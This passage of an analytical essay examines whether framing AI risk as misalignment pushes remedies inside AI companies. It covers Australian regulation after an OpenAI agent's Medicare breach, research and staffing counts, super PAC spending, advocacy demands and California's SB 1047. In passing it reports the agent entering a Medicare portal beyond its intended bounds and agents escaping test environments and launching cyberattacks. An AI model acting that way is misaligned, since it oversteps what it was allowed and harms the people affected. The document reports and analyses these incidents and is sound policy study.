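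A company that blames misalignment and asks for a law in response departs from the path that critics of the misalignment framing describe. But the company would still do the monitoring itself, and it would usually be the first to judge whether a breach was material, since it might be the only one that knew. Lehane did not say how many days "prompt" allows. He published the statement on September 9. OpenAI emailed Services Australia the same day, California time, four weeks after its security team had recorded the breach.

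Australia's plans would put more of the judgment outside the company. On November 10 Albanese announced legislation covering every frontier company operating in the country. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). They would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The companies would still design most of the controls and decide how to train their models.

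These plans were under way before the breach gave them momentum. On September 18, six days before the government published the terms of its review, Cam Wilson (2026) reported in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that draft national standards already covered the safety of frontier models.

The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. Some are tentative, such as one asking it to "consider" compulsory reporting of misaligned behavior. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty by itself. Another recommendation suggests a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. The company could still choose between retraining an agent and restricting its access, but a court could later decide that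 it had done too little. The government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027.

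## Do money, research and public opinion follow the framing?

The Australian review is one government's reaction to one breach. To show that the misalignment framing generally steers remedies into AI companies, critics would need evidence that effort is moving in-house, that the framing is the reason, and that external constraints are getting less support as a result. Paper counts and budgets can show where effort goes, but they are much weaker evidence of why it goes there or what people would have done if they had described the danger differently.

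### What companies and universities publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category based on its title and abstract. Thirty-one papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability. Ten tried to make models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine tested models for dangerous abilities. None were about limiting the harm an already misaligned model could do, although Google DeepMind included such measures in its plan the following year.

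All of this is in-house work, as the critics would expect, but Delaney and colleagues left out research on correcting models already in use, on technical tools for regulators, and on protecting the places where people use AI, so the study could hardly have found anything else. Their figures show which in-house fixes the companies preferred, but not whether those fixes displaced other work. Delaney and colleagues also cautioned that companies don't publish some of their safety research, for instance because it would help competitors.

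In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, including research on products after release. Researchers at five companies and six American universities published the papers between January 2020 and March 2025. Company papers clustered increasingly around alignment and testing, mostly before release, while research on bias came to depend on universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers matched keywords from areas where Strauss and colleagues saw high stakes after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and attempts to persuade users.

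Universities did little better, at 6 percent. If the companies' framing or their profits were the whole explanation, academics should have filled more of the gap. One obstacle is that companies have logs of how their chatbots behave with customers, while outsiders mostly have to study incidents that reach the press and the few collections of chats that have become public. Strauss and colleagues think companies have good reason to keep the logs private, because the logs could expose bias or privacy leaks and lead to lawsuits. They want a rule that gives accredited researchers and auditors access, which would be an external constraint whose justification doesn't depend on whether people call the harm misalignment.

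The newest and by far the largest count is Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten major conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, which Silva defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Ethics papers, on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

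Ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable, but nobody can measure that.

Silva's comparison of what the two groups of papers contain is more useful to the critics.

| Share of papers that | Ethics (4,226 papers) | Safety (2,182 papers) |
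|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 77.8% | 11.3% |
| draw on systems already in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| use evidence from audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| deal mainly with governance, law, policy or auditing | 8.5% | 1.9% |

Work on outside checks is over four times as common among the ethics papers as among the safety papers. Some of this difference arises because Silva looked at machine learning conferences, where lawyers and policy researchers who fear misalignment rarely send their work. Some of it comes from the definitions, because a paper about a chatbot's social bias usually counted as ethics. Silva chose the narrow definition of safety to match the one that frontier companies use in their safety frameworks.

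Most of those frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Under most of them, a company whose model treats Black customers worse than white ones has not crossed any threshold that would require it to act.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Several papers in Silva's collection show that filters for toxic language, which companies use to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. These papers describe the harm as an ethical problem, and most appeared at general conferences where safety researchers also publish. Entman's point about what a frame leaves out applies well here, because the safety literature leaves out a harm caused by a safety measure.

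### Would companies do this work anyway?

Companies may do alignment research because it helps sell products, as Dai argued, regardless of how people describe the danger. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: a company's reputation, its need to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of the research for its products. Training on human feedback, Dai's main example, scored well on usefulness and was the largest category in their count.

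They identified three kinds of research that companies had little reason to expand: building small demonstrations of misalignment to test remedies on, studying how several AI systems affect each other, and designing systems that are safe from the start. They expected slow progress in these areas unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for the work. They did not consider the beliefs of founders and staff, which may matter because all three companies said reducing large-scale AI risk was an important reason for their founding.

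The figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a rough test of the commercial explanation. Over the whole period, the universities published more than two generative AI papers for every one from the companies. On misinformation the ratio was nearly seven to one, with 53 papers against 8. On hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies it was almost even, with 28 against 24. A customer who gets a wrong answer may cancel a subscription, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. The numbers are small and come from keyword searches, but they are consistent with companies focusing their research on the faults their customers notice.

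Fear of misalignment explains the figures less well. If it set the research agenda, researchers should be writing many papers about models that scheme against their developers and about ways to contain them. Silva found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous abilities and biological risk combined, or 1.3 percent of the safety total, and 761 on interpretability alone. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits academics because they can study it without access to the largest models and publish the results. But Silva's count misses work that companies publish only on their own websites, which may include much of the research on scheming.

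A reputation for safety can also help a company even when its safety research doesn't change the product. After a dispute over OpenAI's safety practices, Lazzaro (2024) reported in Fortune that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic recruit researchers.

The timing doesn't separate these explanations, because the commercial boom and the talk of extinction both came just before the growth in research. In Silva's data, safety papers rose from 1.5 percent of the total in 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 leading scientists and chief executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT may have drawn investment into AI and then, because development sped up, made more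 people worry about where it would lead.

The two causes may also reinforce each other. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to correct before release, rather than as a pattern of unequal results to measure in use. A company could sincerely adopt that view and also find it good for business.

### Staff and computing power

AI companies employ few people to work on safety. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI two or three. The count is rough because the companies share no definition of a safety job. For example, someone who improves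 training on human feedback might or might not be counted.

Publications suggest a much larger effort, but they overrepresent safety because companies have little reason to publish the methods that make their models more powerful. Strauss and colleagues classed 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers as safety and reliability research. Blog posts are no more reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort titles from three companies' websites, and reported that the safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but it probably missed the separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts.

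Computing power would be a better measure, because safety research competes for the same chips as everything else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 capacity would have been only about 2 percent of the company's capacity two years later.

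In a scenario, Gan assumes that a frontier company gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, 50 percent to building stronger models and 45 percent to customers. Gan notes that an outsider would struggle to check such a division, since work on safety can also make a model more capable. With *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

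According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of roughly $9.7 billion in total spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Britain's £15 million alignment project is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's figure.

These figures count against the claim that the framing has drawn great resources into in-house fixes. Critics can reply that a company benefits if it persuades legislators that alignment research is the answer, however few people it employs to do that research. This version of the critique is more plausible, but budgets cannot test it, and the evidence would have to come from legislators.

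### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their investors spent money to keep legislators from regulating AI, instead of relying on the framing to do so. They spent it through super PACs, which American law allows to spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. Its backers also include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking state rules on AI and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

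A network called Public First started some months later to counter it. Public First says it supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be used for elections.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, about as much as Britain's whole alignment project, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores lost his race for Congress in June.

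The networks then put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which reports on the same analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash. The network had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Candidates lose for many reasons, so the defeats are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

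The split between the networks runs against the critics' expectation. Anthropic, which talks about misaligned models more than most companies do, gave money to support regulation. The people who wanted to stop state rules were financiers and an executive of a company that had published its own alignment plans. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's own employees sided with Anthropic and donated to the side that wanted outside rules, even though people who work close to the models could be expected to have the most faith in fixing them.

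Critics still have grounds for suspicion. Both networks depend partly on people who run or own AI companies, and Public First promises only to be stricter than a rival that opposes most state rules. A company that funds a campaign for regulation may prefer rules it already follows.

### What extinction headlines do to opinion

Many critics believe that warnings about extinction distract the public from the harms AI causes now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans.

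One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was and how serious it would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected those ratings.

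| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Seriousness of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, since some would succeed by chance. Both increases in the first row and the February increase in the second remained significant after the correction. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual standard for significance and disappeared in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

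This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, at least for people who read a few headlines once. It bears less directly on whether talk of misalignment affects which remedies people favor, because a reader could remain just as worried about bias and still conclude that the remedy for dangerous AI is better training. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants whether they would support a petition for responsible AI and, in May, whether they supported policies to govern AI, but the main text of their article reports only the risk ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of extinction affects which subjects institutions take up, what they fund and what regulators focus on.

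A more direct experiment would describe the same event to randomly assigned groups and vary only the diagnosis. One group might read that OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal because it pursued its objective in a way nobody intended, and another that OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards. Both would then choose among retraining the agent, requiring a license and letting victims sue. If the first group chose retraining more often, that would show the causal link the critics claim. The result might not carry over to policy, though, because a few officials and legislators write the rules, and they hear many diagnoses over several years.

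Experts do not seem to see AI risk mainly as misalignment either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so no concern dominated. Concentration of power is a structural risk, which a company cannot remove by training a model differently.

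Public opinion about AI in 2026 had several sources. Sledge attributes the super PACs' retreat to anger over data centers and the threat to jobs, neither of which has much to do with a model's objectives. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention to AI risk surged in September after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the fear that AI could cause human extinction. The chief executives of frontier companies added to that attention by calling for a slowdown. In this case the most alarming account of AI led to talk of slowing down, although the executives calling for it could have slowed their own companies without anyone's permission.

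## What do people who fear misalignment ask governments to do?

Many of the people who use the misalignment framing most have spent years asking governments to inspect frontier companies, make them pay for harm or stop them altogether. Safety advocates cite this record as their main reply to critics who say the framing steers people toward in-house fixes. If it did, they argue, the people who use it most should be the most content to leave the remedy to the companies.

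### The 2023 letter and its seven recommendations

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and has since collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a halt that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not quickly agree. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

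The signatories thought the danger lay in the models, which not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They still concluded that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", words that Snoswell or the Marxian critics could have written. The letter also cited a paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru had co-written. Gebru and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days because they thought it focused on imagined future minds and neglected present harms such as the exploitation of workers.

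The following month the institute published a brief for legislators, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), with seven recommendations that governments could adopt whether or not the companies stopped.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Audits and certification | Outside auditors certify general-purpose and other high-risk models before release. The developer must show that it has reduced the risks and disclose those that remain. |
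| Compute regulation | A company completes a risk assessment before it gets access to large amounts of computing power. Chip and cloud suppliers check who their customers are. |
| National agencies | A public body decides which systems need oversight, demands impact assessments and can act on the results. |
| Liability | Developers of general-purpose systems pay for the harm they cause even if they were not careless, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. |
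| Measures against leaks | Developers embed hidden marks in their models, so that they can identify and sue whoever leaks a copy. |
| Research funding | Governments pay for more work on alignment, reliability and interpretability. |
| Standards for AI content | Chatbots disclose that they are machines, and people can trace synthetic images and recordings to their origin. |

Technical safety research is one of seven things the institute asked governments for. The institute wanted governments to pay for this research because it thought companies spent too little on it. It estimated that about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe and aligned in 2022, when private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI. It also proposed that any new national AI laboratory reserve at least a quarter of its resources for safety.

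The audits, the compute rules, the agencies and the liability would each let somebody outside the company withhold approval, withhold computing power or demand money. The hidden marks would not restrain developers, since they mainly protect a company's property from theft. The brief also covered problems that have little to do with a model's objectives, such as a credit-scoring system that discriminates against an ethnic group and a chatbot that recommends the drugs its owner profits from.

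Critics could still object that these proposals gave companies too much influence over the rules. The letter's signatories wanted the laboratories to write the shared safety rules with independent experts, before outsiders audited them. The brief proposed certifying developers that had taken "appropriate measures", but did not define the phrase. As with SB 53, whoever defines the terms decides much of what the rule requires, and in 2023 the companies were the most likely to define them.

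### Why MIRI put politics before research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a harder case for the critics, because it spent two decades on technical research before it prioritized politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call the alignment problem.

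MIRI described the history of its research in a strategy update published in early 2024. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of how a reasoning agent should work, and from 2017 on a new program that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", and the organization spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

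MIRI had long thought that a worldwide agreement to stop would be so hard to reach that a technical solution was the better hope. By 2023 it had less faith in alignment research, because progress was slow and most of the field, in its view, either worked on side issues or started by assuming the main difficulty away. It also had more faith in politics, because the release of ChatGPT had made legislators and the public more willing to listen. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI still thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but rated every other plan it knew of lower.

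MIRI therefore ranked policy and communications above research. It preferred that governments agree to and enforce an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. By the end of 2024 MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research. It continued to support some alignment work.

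Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, put advanced chips under international monitoring and outlaw the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient. MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty, which they acknowledge would give up America's lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

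MIRI opposes building superintelligence now but says that never building it would be an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, and that the enhanced humans should then solve alignment. A company's alignment team has no part in that plan. Few legislators are likely to adopt a plan that depends on human enhancement, so the moratorium is the part that matters politically.

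These demands depend on MIRI's pessimism about alignment research. In the discussion below the strategy update, a defender of the new direction conceded that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. One reader disputed that premise, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, so their failure is little evidence that it is hopeless. The same reader pointed out that physicists searched for the ether for decades before Einstein made it unnecessary. Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to succeed, even if the success was an illusion.

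One member of MIRI's staff, whom the update calls only Lisa, dissented. She wanted the organization to keep a substantial focus on research, but on questions that regulators face, such as which measurements a safety standard should use. She also expected to achieve more in the following one to three years by persuading decision-makers at the companies than by waiting for regulation. Technical research of the kind she proposed can support regulation as well as compete with it, because a regulator who wants to refuse a license needs a test that the model can fail, and someone has to develop that test.

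### The campaigns against superintelligence

As a charity, MIRI can do only limited political work, and it cooperates with groups that are freer to campaign. Two of the best-known campaign groups, PauseAI and ControlAI, work in very different ways.

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 as a volunteer movement. It wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to make them safe and the public can control them democratically. Its members protest outside company offices and AI summits and write to their representatives. ControlAI, based in London, focuses on legislators. Its staff brief them individually and ask them to sign a public call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by the end of 2025. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence and leave ordinary AI products alone,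 so its demand is narrower than PauseAI's but would be more permanent.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The institute lists 134,015 signatures from people with very different politics, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

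The 2025 statement's brevity probably helped it attract signatories, who did not have to agree on who would enforce the ban or when a model would count as superintelligent. Leaving out these details also makes it easier for companies to accept than the 2023 letter, which set the limit at GPT-4 and so would have stopped training runs they were planning at the time. The 2025 statement would ban a kind of system that did not yet exist, and a company could keep training larger models while insisting that none of them was superintelligent.

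The demand for public consent is the statement's best answer to the critics, though. Even if alignment research produced the scientific consensus that a company could control a superintelligence, the signatories would still want the company to wait until the public agreed. PauseAI similarly insists on democratic control. Both demands would make the decision to build a political one even after engineers had solved the technical problem, which is close to what Dai and Snoswell asked for.

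The institute has since moved further in this direction. In March 2026 it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns of the structural risk that companies racing to replace people could concentrate power in unaccountable institutions.

### What advocates think of the companies' alignment research

Some of the harshest criticism of company alignment research now comes from people who do it. When Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though not fake, and argued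 that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of technology.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The probability is his personal estimate, but the lack of a plan concerns his own job. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, said researchers have no reliable way to align such systems and can only "nudge" them toward better behavior, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

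Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, describes AI risk as misalignment. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he says that year's incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks, are examples of it. Five days later, in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He also complained to the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026).

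Bengio and the outside critics agree about the companies' incentives. He writes that safety efforts sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship, and Dai thinks alignment work often becomes product development. MIRI complains that most of the field avoids the hard part of the problem, which resembles Dai's worry that training on preferences changes little besides how a chatbot sounds.

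Dai would let OpenAI and Anthropic continue, while MIRI wants both to stop because it considers alignment research hopeless in the time available. The people who fear misalignment most are therefore asking for a far stricter limit than Dai, who thinks that fear misdirects attention. Dai's questions are broader, however, because a moratorium on large training runs would not settle whether a court should use an existing algorithm.

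### Whether to leave the frontier companies

If company safety work is inadequate, the people who do it have to decide whether to continue. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work to consider whether they wanted to join an effort that might push humanity toward the brink.

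Bengio admitted that he had once made the same mistake. For years he played down warnings about AI because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he believed what he needed to in order to continue it. He also quoted Coxon's account of the mood at the companies, where many people had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as they could. He rejected the two usual excuses for the race, that China must not get there first and that each company trusts only itself to behave well.

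Bengio grants one argument for staying at an AI company, that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders and can use both to make things better. Staff also fear that if they leave, less conscientious people will take their place. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, joined Anthropic in late 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that he went to help design the character of the company's Claude models.

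Staying also lets people speak with an authority that outsiders lack. Hubinger's admission carried weight because he still held the job. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. If everyone who shares Bengio's fears resigned, the next such letter would have few signatures, and the remaining staff would be those least inclined to object. Safety teams are so small that a few dozen resignations would matter, but nobody has good evidence on whether they would slow the companies down or just leave their models less safe.

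Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he asks for less than MIRI does, and would count it as a win if AI merely kept improving at its present pace. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses under stricter rules, and meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks, with independent assessors checking. He doubts that the public will demand a slowdown while it cannot see what happens inside the companies.

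### What the reply leaves unanswered

Critics of the misalignment framing can point out that many of these advocates still do technical work. Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies ask them to, and he has put much of his effort into LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* quotes critics who expect his approach to be less solid in practice than on paper, and possibly too late to matter. But LawZero is a technical fix developed outside the frontier companies. It has no shareholders, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Critics of the framing object mainly to who controls the remedy, and LawZero addresses much of that objection.

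Critics have a stronger case when they question the advocates' independence. METR can examine a company's unreleased models only with the company's permission, which the company may withdraw if the findings are too embarrassing. Some of the advocates' funding also comes from people with a stake in the industry. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation has made large grants to MIRI. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

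Shared funding does not seem to have softened the demands, since MIRI took the grants and still wants Anthropic to stop training frontier models. It could have a less visible effect by helping groups that work well with companies grow faster than those that do not. The Future of Life Institute is less exposed to this problem because its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

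The advocates have also won very little of what they asked for. Two months after the 2023 letter, the institute admitted in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Elon Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated xAI the month it came out, and xAI became a frontier company. Anthropic has dropped its voluntary pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The treaty attempt Bengio cites, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, collapsed within a year.

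Critics sometimes add that talk of extinction is good advertising because it makes the product sound all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had resigned from the company that would have benefited. Senator Bernie Sanders cited AI builders' own admission that their technology could threaten humanity's future when he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

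Even companies that wanted to slow down together would need help from a government. Benton thinks engineers can build the technical means to manage the pace of AI progress. He says political will is missing, and so is legal protection for competitors who agree to restrain themselves, since they could face antitrust liability.

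## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 show?

In 2024 people who fear misaligned AI nearly got a modest version of their demands into law. California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The written positions of companies, investors, researchers and advocates show who wanted a binding limit on frontier companies and what reasons the others gave for opposing one.

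### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It would also have applied to any company that spent more than $10 million on further training such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

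The bill concerned "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This last category describes misalignment fairly closely, while the others mostly concern misuse. Harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere did not count.

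Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, publish a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. The protocol was a compulsory version of the safety frameworks that several companies already had. The shutdown duty did not cover copies other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned release and such use if an unreasonable risk remained. Because the ban covered internal use, a company could not have avoided it just by keeping a model private.

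From 2026, the bill would have required each developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the report with secrets removed. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers would have been protected from retaliation if they took concerns to the state attorney general or labor commissioner, even if the company had broken no law. Businesses that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

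The bill gave the attorney general the power to sue developers. The fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or $10 million if that power had cost $100 million. Fines for later violations could reach 30 percent. The attorney general could seek these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but could also seek damages and court orders. Employees could ask a court to stop retaliation, but other victims would have had to rely on existing law.

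### How much of this lay outside the companies

| Requirement | Who would have worked out the details | What an outsider could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | The developer | The attorney general could read it in full, and a court could find it careless |
| Tests before use or release | The developer | Auditors could examine the records |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | The developer, at first | The attorney general could ask a court to stop the release |
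| Annual audit | An auditor whom the developer chose, under state rules | The auditor could report failures but not block a release |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The legislature | Employees could go straight to the state |

SB 1047 would have left most of the safety work inside AI companies, as its supporters said. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no license, relied on companies' assessments of their own risk and did not impose strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute had asked for a year earlier.

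In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would also have considered whether its protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of companies with comparable models. If the whole industry was careless, a careless company would have looked normal, although the bill did not make this factor decisive.

Still, the bill would have taken some decisions away from the companies. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt development. Under SB 1047, a company could also have changed its protocol, but it would have had to publish the change within 30 days, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have applied regardless of the change.

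SB 1047 would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach four weeks after its security team recorded it. But the report would have gone to California's attorney general, not to the victim, and only if the incident had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A break-in at a website that publishes health statistics might not have qualified.

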